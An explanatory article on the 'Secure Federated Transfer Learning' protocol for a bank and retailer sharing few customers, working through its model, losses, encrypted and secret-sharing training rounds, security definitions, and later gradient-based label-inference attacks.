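# "Secure Federated Transfer Learning": the protocol paper by Yang Liu, Qiang Yang and colleagues

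## The problem the paper sets, and the model it trains

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several owners, without moving any owner's raw data. Its usual forms require the owners to hold either the same kind of records about different people or different records about the same people. In *Secure Federated Transfer Learning*, Liu, Chen and Yang (2018) proposed a method for two organisations whose data overlap little in either people or kinds of record. They called it federated transfer learning (FTL), after transfer learning, the older practice of applying what a model has learned from plentiful data to a related task where data are scarce.

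In the paper's business example, a bank (Party A) has six months of payment and bill records for its customers and knows who defaulted. These known outcomes, "defaulted" or "did not", are the labels. A retailer (Party B) has only demographic data, such as age, sex, education and marital status, and wants to predict which of its own customers are likely to default. Some people are customers of both. Liu and colleagues had no real bank and retailer to work with, so they simulated the pair by splitting a public file of 30,000 credit-card records in two.

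The obvious approach would be to pool the two files, but Liu and colleagues start from the claim that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, prohibits organisations from exchanging data directly. This claim is too strong, because an organisation may share personal data under the GDPR if it has a lawful basis, such as the customer's consent. In *Federated Machine Learning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) more carefully describe pooling as forbidden "in many situations". Even where sharing is legal, a bank has good reason to prefer a method in which no customer record leaves the bank, and it would hardly want to give a shop a list of its defaulters.

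The paper is part of a larger argument that Qiang Yang was making at the time. Yang and colleagues argue that most companies' data sit on "isolated islands". Competition, privacy rules and administrative friction keep firms, and sometimes departments within a firm, from combining their data. In the lecture slides *GDPR Data Shortage and AI*, Yang (2019) distinguishes two kinds of shortage. Yang recommends transfer learning when data sets are small (a lender may have only about 100 large loans to learn from), and federated learning when data are plentiful but scattered among owners. Companies often have both problems and so need both methods, which FTL combines.

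### Where the method fits

Each party holds a table of data with one row per person and one column per feature. Yang and colleagues classify federated learning by which parts of the tables match.

In horizontal federated learning, the parties' datasets have the same columns but different rows. For example, two regional banks record the same things about their customers but share hardly any customers. Google's early system, in which Android phones jointly update one model, is also horizontal. In vertical federated learning, the datasets cover the same rows with different columns. A bank and an online shop in the same city, for example, both have records on most of the residents but record different things about them.

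In *An Introduction to Federated Learning*, Yang says that vertical learning gives the parties more features but fewer people, because they can train only on the people they share. In a toy table from Yang's 2019 slides, a shop has customers 1 to 7, and a bank has customers 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, with labels. Vertical training uses only the four shared customers out of ten. The resulting model needs both parties' columns to make a prediction, so it cannot make one for the shop's customers 5, 6 and 7.

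FTL is designed for cases like this one, where the two tables have different rows and columns apart from a small overlap, here three customers. The parties use the customers they share to learn a common representation, a short list of numbers that can describe a customer of either party, and then apply it to customers of only one party. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank in China and an e-commerce company in the United States.

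The term "federated transfer learning" has since broadened, so a literature search for it also finds work on other problems. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) keeps the division into horizontal, vertical and transfer. But Guo, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning*, use the term for almost any combination of federated and transfer learning, even when the parties have identical columns and differ only in their kinds of customers. They class the original two-party case as vertical federated learning because, they say, there has been little research on it.

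### Two versions of the paper

Liu, Chen and Yang released the first version in December 2018. It has a single protocol, built on additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a party add numbers it cannot read. It also describes a way to test the model, called transfer cross-validation. A divides its labelled customers into K groups and sets one aside. The two parties train on the rest and predict labels for B's customers. They then train again with those labels added, and A checks the new model against the group it set aside. They repeat this for every group and average the results. This method is useful because it tests the model on the bank's labels, when the retailer has few or none. As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues also train an ordinary model on the labelled overlap alone, and advise the parties to skip the transfer if that model does better.

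Ten months later, in *Secure and Efficient Federated Transfer Learning*, Sharma, Xing and colleagues (2019) kept the model but replaced the encryption with secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking parts. They considered the encryption too slow for practical use. Yang Liu and Yan Kang were co-authors, and Chaoping Xing, the second author, had already advised on the 2018 protocol.

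An expanded version of the paper appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2020. It adds Kang and Xing as authors and presents a secret-sharing protocol alongside the encrypted one. It drops transfer cross-validation, so the 2018 text is still the one to consult on validation.

### The data each party holds

Liu and colleagues define four sets.

| Set | Contents | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| $D_A$ | $N_A$ customers of A, with A's features and a label, +1 or −1 | A |
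| $D_B$ | $N_B$ customers of B, with B's features and no label | B |
| $D_{AB}$ | the $N_{AB}$ people who appear in both files | each party holds its own features |
| $D_c$ | the $N_c$ overlapping people with a label available for training | B holds the features, A the label |

In the credit case +1 can stand for "defaulted". The parties' features need not be the same, or even equal in number.

The relation between $D_{AB}$ and $D_c$ is slightly odd. Read literally, the definition of $D_A$ gives every customer of A a label, so every overlapping person should have one and the two sets should coincide. Liu and colleagues nevertheless keep them apart, and in one experiment on the credit data they use 200 training samples and 6,000 overlapping ones. A real bank could easily be in that position, since it knows many customers whose loans have not yet run long enough to count as good or bad. (6,000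 is also a fifth of the records in that file. "Few shared customers" is a relative term here.)

The method needs some people to appear in both parties' data. Only the people in $D_{AB}$ show how patterns in the bank's columns correspond to patterns in the retailer's, and the parties can check predictions made from B's features against true answers only for the people in $D_c$. With no shared people, the parties would have two unrelated models. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a later method, by other researchers, in which the parties share some features instead of some people, but notes that most FTL methods still assume shared people.

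The bank and the retailer also have to find out which customers they share. Liu and colleagues assume they have already done this, and suggest comparing customer IDs in masked form, for instance with RSA encryption. Such matching can hide the customers who are not shared, but it tells the bank which of its customers use the retailer, and vice versa, before any training begins.

### The model without encryption

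Leave the secrecy aside for a moment and suppose that A and B trust each other completely. Each runs its own neural network on its own features:

$$u_i^A = \mathrm{Net}^A(x_i^A), \qquad u_j^B = \mathrm{Net}^B(x_j^B).$$

The outputs are the hidden representations. The inputs may differ in length, but both outputs have the same length $d$, so a bank customer can be compared with a shop customer. In the experiments, the networks are stacked autoencoders, which learn to compress their input into a few numbers from which they can rebuild it. For the credit data, Liu and colleagues used one layer of 32 neurons.

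To score a customer of B, the model compares that customer's representation with those of all A's labelled customers. The rule for doing so is the translator function:

$$\varphi(u_j^B) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} y_i^A \,(u_i^A \cdot u_j^B).$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It roughly measures how alike two representations are. The model therefore adds up the labels of A's customers, each weighted by how similar that customer is to the person in question, and the sign of the total is the prediction.

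The sum has a convenient property. Since $u_j^B$ is the same in every term, it comes out of the sum:

$$\varphi(u_j^B) = \Phi^A \cdot u_j^B, \qquad \Phi^A = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i=1}^{N_A} y_i^A u_i^A.$$

A now contributes only one summary vector of $d$ numbers to each prediction, however many customers the bank has. Liu and colleagues allow other prediction functions, provided they split in the same way into a part from A and a part from B.

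A small example, with $d = 2$, shows the arithmetic. A has two customers. One has the representation (0.8, 0.2) and the label +1, the other has (0.2, 0.6) and the label −1. The summary vector is

$$\Phi^A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8,\,0.2) - (0.2,\,0.6)\big] = (0.3,\,-0.2).$$

B has a customer with the representation (0.5, 0.1). The score is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is positive, so the model assigns the label +1. Calculating the score from the inner products with A's two customers gives the same result, since they are 0.42 and 0.16, and half their difference is 0.13.

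The translator function comes from *Weakly-Shared Deep Transfer Networks for Heterogeneous-Domain Knowledge Propagation* by Shu, Qi and colleagues (2015), which did not address privacy. They wanted to classify images using a few labelled images, plenty of labelled text, and a set of texts and images that occurred together. The bank and the retailer are in the same arrangement, with the bank corresponding to the text and the retailer to the images. Liu and colleagues take an average where Shu and colleagues take a plain sum, which rescales the score but never changes its sign. They also leave out a penalty that kept the upper layers of the two networks similar, which in a federation would require the parties to compare their weights. The 2018 version credits Shu and colleagues for the function, but the 2020 version does not cite them.

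One weakness of the function is that it has no constant term and no correction for unequal classes. The autoencoders in the experiments end in a sigmoid, so every entry of a representation lies between 0 and 1 and every inner product is positive. Suppose the bank has twenty customers, one like the defaulter in the example and nineteen like the other. The summary vector becomes (−0.15, −0.56), and B's customer now scores −0.131. Because both entries of the vector are negative, everyone else also scores below zero, whatever their data. Training can adjust the networks to compensate, but anyone with a realistic share of defaulters, far below one half, should check for this. In their image experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled the data to keep the two classes balanced.

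### What training minimises

Training looks for the network weights that make a total loss as small as possible. The loss has three parts.

The prediction loss covers the labelled overlap, where the model's score can be compared with the truth:

$$L_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i^A \varphi(u_i^B)}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss, which is small when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude. If B's customer in the example is the same person as A's first customer, the true label is +1 and the loss is 0.630. If the true label were −1, the loss would be 0.760. A score of zero, a pure guess, gives a loss of 0.693 for either label.

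The alignment loss covers all overlapping people, labelled or not. A person who appears in both files should get similar representations from both networks:

$$L_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N_{AB}} \ell_2(u_i^A, u_i^B).$$

For $\ell_2$, Liu and colleagues suggest either the squared distance between the two representations or the negative inner product, $-u_i^A \cdot u_i^B$, which they use in their experiments. For the shared customer in the example, this loss is −0.42. Minimizing it alone would push every entry of every representation up to 1, so the other losses are needed to keep customers distinguishable.

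The 2018 text mistakenly defines the alignment loss with a minus sign in front of the sum. A program that followed this definition would push the two representations of the same person apart. Sharma and colleagues repeat the error, but in both papers the expanded formula for the total loss has the correct plus sign.

Last comes regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the networks from memorising their training data. $L_3^A$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights in A's network, and $L_3^B$ the same for B's. The total is

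$$L = L_1 + \gamma L_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(L_3^A + L_3^B),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are fixed numbers that set the importance of alignment and regularisation. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a value from the image experiments, the shared customer in the example adds 0.630 − 0.021 = 0.609 to the total before regularisation. The parties reduce $L$ by gradient descent: they work out how the loss would change with each weight, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat.

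### What has to stay hidden, and from whom

Each party can compute its own regularisation penalty alone, but the prediction loss and the inner product in the alignment loss require multiplying A's numbers by B's. If the parties exchanged their representations directly, each would see a compressed description of the other's customers, so Liu and colleagues protect these joint calculations cryptographically.

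Additively homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a party calculate with numbers that it cannot read. For example, B creates a public key, which only encrypts, and a private key, which decrypts. B gives A the public key and keeps the private one. If Enc(u) is the encryption of u, A can produce Enc(u + v) from Enc(u) and Enc(v), and Enc(nu) from Enc(u) and a number n that it knows. Only B can decrypt the results. Additively HE does not allow anyone to multiply two encrypted numbers together, or to take the exponential or logarithm of one. The translator function works within these limits because A knows its own summary vector and can multiply B's encrypted entries by it. The logistic loss involves an exponential and a logarithm, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation, the Taylor loss.

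Secret sharing splits numbers into parts instead of encrypting them. To share 0.5, B might split it into 7.3 and −6.8, keep one part and send the other to A. To share 0.1, it might use −2.4 and 2.5. Each party adds the parts it has, getting 4.9 and −4.3, which are parts of the correct sum, 0.6. Real systems draw the parts at random from a fixed range of integers, so that nobody can learn the number from one part alone. Multiplying by a known constant is equally easy. To multiply two shared numbers, the parties have to exchange messages. As Sharma and colleagues explain, each such multiplication also uses up a fresh set of shared random values, called a Beaver triple, which the parties must prepare beforehand.

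Both of the paper's protocols assume honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) parties, which follow every step of the protocol but keep all the messages they receive and try to learn what they can from them. Liu and colleagues also assume that an adversary controls at most one of the two parties. A malicious party may depart from the protocol, for instance by sending false values to see how the other party's answers change. Sharma and colleagues built a variant for malicious parties, though it still assumes that each party does the calculations on its own data honestly.

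## Running the two protocols, step by step

Homomorphic encryption (HE) cannot compute the exponential and the logarithm in the logistic loss. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem for vertical federated learning in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*. They replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, which they named the Taylor loss. Liu and colleagues later used the same approximation.

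### The Taylor loss

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\varphi}\big) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\varphi + \tfrac{1}{8}\,(y\varphi)^2$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\varphi$ the model's score, so $y\varphi$ is positive when the model is right. The approximation is very accurate near zero and poor further out:

| $y\varphi$ | Exact loss | Taylor loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 2.193 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
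| 0.13 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.693 |

The exact loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a correct answer. The Taylor loss reaches its minimum at a score of 2 and then rises, so a correct score of 4 has the same loss as a pure guess, which scores 0, and training pulls it back towards 2. With 32 sigmoid outputs per customer, as in the credit test, a score can in principle approach 32, although a balanced set of labels keeps the summary vector, and so the scores, much smaller. Hardy and colleagues found that rescaling the features to a standard range was enough for good results. In FTL the features pass through a network first, so checking the scores themselves is safer.

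Adding more terms to the series would not help much. It has no cubic term, and Hardy and colleagues point out that the fourth- and fifth-order versions take negative values, so they are useless as losses to minimise. The sixth-order version takes a lot of computation under encryption and gave no significant gain in their experiments.

The Taylor loss in effect replaces the logistic function with a straight line during training, and some evidence suggests this is too crude. In *SecureML* (2017), which describes a system for training on secret-shared data, Mohassel and Zhang found that they needed polynomials of degree 10 or more to approach the accuracy of the true logistic function. But in Liu and colleagues' image tests, the exact and approximate losses performed about equally well. It is probably worth repeating this comparison on unencrypted trial data before building the protocol.

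The 2018 paper has a sign error here. It gives the middle term as $\tfrac{1}{2}C(y)\varphi$ with $C(y) = y$, but $C(y)$ should be $-y$. With the wrong sign, the shared customer from the example, a defaulter with a score of 0.13, gets a loss of 0.760 instead of 0.630. That is the loss for the opposite label, so a program that followed the formula would train the model to give wrong answers. Liu and colleagues corrected the sign in 2020, but Sharma and colleagues had already copied the error. Sharma and colleagues also define the labels as 0 and 1, but these formulas require −1 and +1. A customer with label 0 would drop out of the summary vector and have the same loss whatever the score.

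The approximation affects only the final loss. Each party runs its own network unencrypted on its own data, and can use any layers and activation functions. Many other secure systems have to approximate every non-linear layer, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. As Sharma and colleagues note, local networks also let the parties use ordinary software such as TensorFlow for most of the work.

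### A training round with encryption

Before training starts, A and B each create a key pair and exchange public keys, so each can compute on data encrypted with the other's key. Hardy and colleagues instead give the only private key to a third-party coordinator, who reads the gradient (how the loss would change with each weight).

With the negative inner product as the alignment loss, one round of the 2018 protocol runs as follows.

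1. Each party runs its network and obtains its hidden representations. A also computes its summary vector $\Phi^A$.
2. A encrypts three components under its own key and sends them to B. For each labelled overlapping person these are the matrix $\tfrac{1}{8}(\Phi^A)^{\top}\Phi^A$, which holds the products of all pairs of entries of the summary vector, and the vector $-\tfrac{1}{2}y_i^A\Phi^A$. For each overlapping person, labelled or not, A adds the vector $-\gamma u_i^A$.
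3. B encrypts four components under its own key and sends them to A. For each labelled overlapping person these are the matrix of products $(u_i^B)^{\top}u_i^B$ and the representation $u_i^B$ itself. For each overlapping person B adds $-u_i^B$, and for the whole network one number, its regularisation penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}L_3^B$.
4. Each party combines the other's encrypted components with its own unencrypted numbers and obtains its own gradient in encrypted form. A also computes the encrypted loss.
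5. Each party adds a fresh random number, a mask, to every entry of its encrypted gradient and sends the result to the other. A sends the encrypted loss along with it.
6. Each party decrypts what it has received and sends it back. B can read the loss, but A's gradient is still hidden under the mask.
7. Each party subtracts its mask and moves its weights a small step against the gradient.
8. A compares the loss with that of the previous round. If it has fallen by no more than a set tolerance, A tells B to stop. Otherwise they begin again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

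The matrices of products in steps 2 and 3 are needed for the squared term in the Taylor loss. A can compute an encrypted score but cannot square it, so B multiplies its own entries together before encrypting them. In the running example, $u^B = (0.5, 0.1)$ gives the products 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01. Under encryption, A multiplies these by the corresponding products from its own vector (0.3, −0.2), which are 0.09, −0.06, −0.06 and 0.04, and adds the results. The total is 0.0169, which is 0.13 squared.

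This makes the messages long. With 32 numbers in a representation, each matrix has 1,024 entries, though 528 would be enough because the matrix is symmetric. Since $y^2 = 1$, A's matrix is the same for every person, so A can save even more by sending it only once per round.

The example also shows how B obtains its gradient in step 4. For the shared customer, with $\gamma = 0.05$, A's two vectors are (−0.15, 0.1) and (−0.04, −0.01). B multiplies A's encrypted matrix by twice its own representation, which gives (0.00975, −0.0065), and adds A's two vectors to the result. The sum, which B cannot read, is (−0.18025, 0.0835). It gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of B's representation of the customer, so increasing the first entry would lower the loss and increasing the second would raise it. B then multiplies the sum by the effect of each of its weights on those entries,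 which it knows from its own network, and adds up the results for all customers. Only these totals, one per weight, are masked and decrypted.

Two details of steps 6 and 8 matter in practice. In the 2018 version, the loss is sent unmasked, so both parties learn it in every round. Liu and colleagues later describe a parallel version in which the parties decrypt a masked loss. The stopping rule ends training when the loss rises as well as when it levels off, so a single bad step is enough to trigger it.

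The encryption also works only on integers, while gradients are decimals. Hardy and colleagues store each number as an encrypted integer and an unencrypted exponent that sets the position of the decimal point. The exponent reveals something about the number's size or precision, so it is best to use the same exponent for every number. This is relevant here because Liu and colleagues used a Python encryption library from N1Analytics, Hardy's group.

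FATE, WeBank's open-source federated learning software, includes an implementation of this protocol. In FATE, the party with the labels is called the guest and the other the host. The implementation supports only two-class problems and works without a coordinator. It also has a "plain mode", which sends all the intermediate numbers unencrypted and so gives no protection. Another option lets each party keep the other's components and use them for several updates, which reduces communication but means that some updates use slightly outdated numbers.

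### Predicting a label

After training, each party has only its own network. B needs A's summary vector to score a customer, so the two must cooperate on every prediction.

For a customer with the representation (0.5, 0.1), B encrypts both numbers under its own key and sends them to A. A multiplies the first by 0.3 and the second by −0.2, then adds the results, which gives an encryption of 0.13. A adds a mask, say 41.7, and sends the sum back. B decrypts it, sees 41.83, and returns that number to A. A subtracts the mask, gets 0.13, and tells B that the label is +1.

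B, the retailer, thus learns the label but not the score. A, the bank, learns the score of someone who may not be its customer, though the protocol doesn't require B to name that person. B needs A for every prediction, and A can count how many B requests.

### Multiplying numbers that neither party knows

The secret-sharing protocol computes the same loss and gradients from shares, and most of the work is multiplication. Suppose the parties hold shares of $M = 3$ and $N = 4$ and want shares of the product. They also hold shares of a Beaver triple, $D = 2$, $E = 5$ and $F = DE = 10$, but neither party knows these three values.

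| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| $N$ | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| $D$ | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| $E$ | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| $F$ | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Each party subtracts its share of $D$ from its share of $M$, and its share of $E$ from its share of $N$. A gets 2 and 3, B gets −1 and −4. They exchange these and add them up, so both now know the differences $\delta = M - D = 1$ and $\varepsilon = N - E = -1$. (The 2020 paper writes $\gamma$ for the latter, the letter it also uses for the weight of the alignment loss.) Each then computes its share of the product $P$:

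$$P_A = M_A\,\varepsilon + \delta N_A + F_A = -8 + 1 + 4 = -3$$

$$P_B = M_B\,\varepsilon + \delta N_B + F_B - \delta\varepsilon = 5 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 15$$

The shares add up to 12. Adding the two lines gives $M\varepsilon + \delta N + F - \delta\varepsilon$. When the definitions are substituted, everything cancels except $MN$, so the shares always add up to $MN$. Only one party may subtract $\delta\varepsilon$. If both did, the result here would be 13.

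Some authors write the same product as $\delta\varepsilon + \varepsilon D + \delta E + F$, which is also correct. But $D$ and $E$ are swapped in Sharma and colleagues' formula for malicious parties, which gives an incorrect result of 6 with these numbers.

The parties learn nothing about $M$ and $N$ from the differences 1 and −1, because $D$ and $E$ are random and unknown to them. This holds only if $D$ and $E$ are each used once. If the parties masked two different numbers with the same $D$, anyone could subtract one difference from the other and learn how far apart the numbers were. *LoByITFL* (2024), which covers another secret-sharing protocol for federated learning, also states this single-use restriction.

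The same method works for matrices, with a random matrix in place of each random number. Mohassel and Zhang show that this saves a good deal of work, because a matrix used in several multiplications needs only one mask. In their linear regression the training data never change, so one mask is enough for the entire training. In FTL the parties need new masks in every round, because they multiply hidden representations, which change whenever the networks do.

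Decimals need care here too. With three decimal places, 0.3 is stored as 300 and 0.5 as 500. Their product is 150,000, so the parties must remove the last three digits to get 150, which represents 0.15. Mohassel and Zhang let each party cut the last digits (binary digits, in their case) off its own share. They prove that, if the range of integers is large enough, the result is almost always off by at most one unit in the last digit.

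### Where the triples come from

The triples do not depend on anyone's data, so the parties can obtain them before training. Liu and colleagues use a third party, called Carlos, to generate them. In the simplest arrangement, Carlos draws $D$ and $E$ at random, multiplies them, splits all three numbers into two shares each, and sends one share of each number to A and the other to B. Carlos then takes no further part and never sees any customer records or representations. *Camel* (2024), which applies secret sharing to a different form of federated learning, also allows a third party to generate the triples in advance.

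Privacy then depends on Carlos not revealing the triples to either party. During training B sees $\delta = M - D$. If Carlos tells B what $D$ was, B can add it to $\delta$ to recover $M$, which may be one of the bank's hidden representations. The helper should therefore have no reason to side with either party, and should delete the triples after sending them.

A and B can also manage without help. Each draws its own random shares of $D$ and $E$, and the product they need is

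$$DE = D_A E_A + D_B E_B + D_A E_B + D_B E_A.$$

A can compute $D_A E_A$ alone, and B can compute $D_B E_B$. For $D_A E_B$, Mohassel and Zhang have B encrypt $E_B$ with additively homomorphic encryption and send it to A, who multiplies it by $D_A$, adds a random mask and sends it back. B decrypts the masked product and keeps it as its share, and A keeps the negative of the mask. They swap roles for $D_B E_A$, and each party then adds its two shares to the product it computed alone. This still requires the encryption that secret sharing was supposed to replace, but the parties can do it in advance.

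Sharma and colleagues make the triples in their protocol for honest-but-curious parties by oblivious transfer, in which a receiver picks one of two messages without learning the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one was picked. The first few transfers take a lot of computation, but the parties can then extend them to a very large number with little more.

### A training round with secret sharing

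In the version by Sharma and colleagues, each party again begins a round by running its own network. The parties then split the numbers used in the joint terms into shares, and use triples to compute shares of the loss and of both gradients. Each party adds any terms it can compute alone, such as its regularisation penalty, to its own share.

A sends B its share of B's gradient. B adds this to its own share to recover the gradient, then updates its weights. B likewise sends A its share of A's gradient, and A updates its weights in the same way. Neither party ever holds both shares of the other's gradient.

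The stop test reveals less information than the one in the 2018 protocol. The parties compare the new loss with the old one while both are still secret-shared, and reveal only whether the improvement is below the tolerance. For a prediction, they compute the score jointly, and A sends B the label.

The table lists what each party can read in the two published versions, apart from its own data. It leaves out the encrypted numbers, shares and masked values that the parties exchange.

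| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| HE (2018), each training round | its own gradient, the loss | its own gradient, the loss |
| HE (2018), each prediction | the score and the label | the label |
| Secret sharing (Sharma and colleagues), each training round | its own gradient, whether to stop | its own gradient, whether to stop |
| Secret sharing (Sharma and colleagues), each prediction | the label | the label |

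Both parties also know which people they have in common and the length of a hidden representation. Of everything a party learns, the gradient needs the most scrutiny, because the party receives a new one every round and it depends on the other party's data.

### Choosing between them

HE is simpler to set up. Two organisations can exchange keys and start without a helper or a stock of triples, but every round is slow because it involves arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Secret sharing is fast once the triples exist, but Liu and colleagues say its main drawback is the need to generate and store them. It needs many triples, since with 6,000 overlapping people and 32 numbers each, the alignment loss alone takes 192,000 multiplications per round.

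Most recent protocols that are ready for practical use move the heavy work to an earlier phase, according to Sun and Makri's survey, *SoK*. Bazba (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning*, ran six protocols and found that the SecureML type used very few resources during the computation itself but needed heavy preparation. A fair comparison with HE has to include that preparation, unless a helper like Carlos takes it on.

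Liu and colleagues also say that secret sharing loses no accuracy. That can be true of the arithmetic, but training on the Taylor loss introduces approximation error under either method. For a bank and a retailer training one model on a few hundred shared customers, homomorphic encryption is probably good enough. If they expect to retrain often or share many thousands of customers, secret sharing is the better choice, provided they can agree on who generates the multiplication triples.

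## What the security theorems guarantee, and what was later found to leak

Liu and colleagues give a security theorem for each protocol, but neither theorem rules out the retailer using its gradients to infer who defaulted. In 2021, three members of the team helped show how well this kind of label inference works in a closely related system.

### What the paper counts as secure

Liu and colleagues call a protocol secure against A if infinitely many different inputs from B would have given A the same output. Security against B is defined the same way, with the roles reversed. They took the definition from a 2004 paper by Du, Han and Chen on joint statistics and present it as a practical alternative to a stricter standard that allows no leakage.

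This definition of security is weak. Suppose the retailer holds each customer's age and yearly spending, and a protocol reveals to the bank every customer's exact age but nothing about spending. The spending could be any number, so infinitely many inputs fit what the bank has seen, and the protocol meets the definition. It would still meet the definition if it also revealed the spending to the nearest euro, because infinitely many numbers round to the same euro.

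The definition protects labels even less. Each label is either +1 or −1, so 200 customers have a huge but finite number of possible label lists, and the infinitely many possible inputs that the definition requires must come from the bank's other data. A protocol could therefore reveal every defaulter to the retailer and still meet the definition, as long as the bank's payment records remained uncertain.

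Cryptographers normally use a stricter test, called simulation. A protocol passes if a program that knows only A's own input and output could produce messages indistinguishable from the ones A receives. A then learns nothing from the messages that it couldn't have worked out from its own input and output. The protocol that reveals ages fails, because no program could produce the ages without B's data. Sharma and colleagues have this standard in mind when they describe an adversary who wants to learn more than "what can be inferred from the output". But simulation doesn't limit what A can learn from the output itself, so if the gradients count as output, a protocol can pass the test and still leak information through them.

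### Theorem 1: homomorphic encryption

Under Theorem 1, the HE protocol is secure by the paper's definition if its encryption is secure. In the proof, Liu and colleagues first note that a party learns nothing from decrypting the other's gradient because it is masked. Each party therefore learns only its own gradient. They argue that A cannot work back from this to B's data, because n equations cannot be solved for more than n unknowns, and that B likewise cannot recover A's data. For predictions, they argue that A sees only one number per customer and B only a label, too little to reveal the other's data.

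The argument about masks is sound, but the argument about equations has a gap because the theorem does not require there to be more unknowns than equations. Whether there are depends on how many people appear in both parties' data and how many features each party has.

The rule also applies only to unknowns that can take any value. Suppose B has worked out that $0.5\,y_1 + 0.3\,y_2 = 0.2$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two customers' labels, each either +1 or −1. This is one equation with two unknowns, but the four possible pairs of labels give 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. Only $y_1 = +1$, $y_2 = -1$ gives 0.2, so B knows both labels.

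### Recovering labels from gradients

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies vertical federated learning protected by homomorphic encryption. Its co-authors include Yan Kang and Qiang Yang, who co-wrote the 2020 version of the FTL paper with Yang Liu. As in FTL, a party sees only its own gradient for a whole batch (the group of people processed in one round) and no readable message about any single person. The attacker follows the protocol and starts with no labelled examples.

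They prove that this party can recover every label if the batch is no larger than the rank of a certain matrix. The matrix has one row per person in the batch, containing the inputs to the last layer of the attacker's network. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others, and it can't exceed the number of inputs. With 100 people and 128 inputs, for example, the attacker normally has enough equations to solve for every person's label exactly.

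Beyond that limit, exact solution is impossible, but the attacker can still search for labels that would have produced the gradient it saw. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on two standard collections of small photographs, giving each party half of every picture. These are the shares of labels they recovered:

| Batch size | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
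| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

Older attacks that start from a few labelled examples did worse, reaching at most 74.8% on CIFAR-10. The search works so well partly because the attacker only has to find out which entry of each person's signal is negative, not the exact values, and many different solutions put the negative entry in the same place.

These percentages may not carry over to loan defaults. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that recovery at first improved as the number of classes grew, so it may be worse with two classes than with ten. Their model also combines the parties' outputs differently than FTL does.

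In *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022) study a problem closer to the bank's. They use a two-class model trained with the same quadratic approximation as FTL, and they assume only that each party obtains its own gradient in every round. Their results for honest-but-curious parties therefore hold whichever cryptographic method produces the gradients.

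They show that B can recover the labels in a batch if the batch is no larger than the number of B's features and the model's scores are still between −2 and 2. Scores usually start near zero. If all weights start at zero and each person's features are scaled to a length of at most 1, their bound for a learning rate of 0.01 covers roughly the first 277 rounds. They also checked the rule on the credit-card file that Liu and colleagues had used. Random starting weights made the recovered labels less reliable there, but also slowed training. (This test checked only whether the signs of the signals match the labels. It did not include solving for the signals.)

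B's features are harder to recover. If B has only one, A can work out its values, but not whether all their signs are reversed. If B has two or more and A doesn't know B's starting weights, Hu and colleagues prove that infinitely many datasets would have given A the same information. This meets the paper's definition of security. But if the batch is small enough, A still learns exactly how much B's data add to each person's score, which may be the most useful thing for a lender to know.

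As a remedy, Hu and colleagues add random noise to the sensitive values before encrypting them, a technique from differential privacy. The parameter ε sets the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more noise. On a task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, B's guesses at the labels were no better than chance even at ε = 0.5, and the model stayed above 90% accuracy with more noise, at ε = 0.2. Hu and colleagues do not claim a formal differential-privacy guarantee. That guarantee usually means hiding whether a person is in the data, which both parties here already know. Zeros and ones are also very easy to tell apart, so a bank would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own task.

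### The same count for FTL

None of these papers counts equations and unknowns for FTL, but the sizes that Liu and colleagues report allow a rough calculation. In one of their image tests, B has 634 features and a single-layer network of 64 neurons, and the parties share 1,396 pairs, each an image with its text tags. For each neuron, B receives 634 gradient entries, one per feature. Each entry is a sum over all the pairs, and the only unknowns in it are one signal per pair. B therefore has 634 equations for 1,396 unknowns and cannot solve them exactly.

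With 600 shared pairs, B generally could. For a labelled person, the signals for all 64 neurons together form the vector

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\varphi_i - 2y_i)\,\Phi^A - \gamma u_i^A.$$

When the score $\varphi_i$ is between −2 and 2, the bracket is negative for a defaulter and positive for everyone else. Hu and colleagues' result has the same condition on the score. For the shared customer in the running example, the vector is (−0.18, 0.08). If that customer had repaid the loan, it would be (0.12, −0.12), which points in almost the opposite direction. B would see two groups of customers, and could tell which group had defaulted by knowing whether just one or two of the customers had.

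The image test is therefore not exactly solvable, but Theorem 1 has no condition that rules out the exactly solvable case for other users. FTL is meant for organisations that share few people. A retailer with 300 shared customers and 600 columns of purchase data could probably solve for every signal, but it could not do so with only a dozen demographic columns. The paper's protocol reduces this risk by processing all shared people in every round, and anyone who switches to small batches to save time loses that protection.

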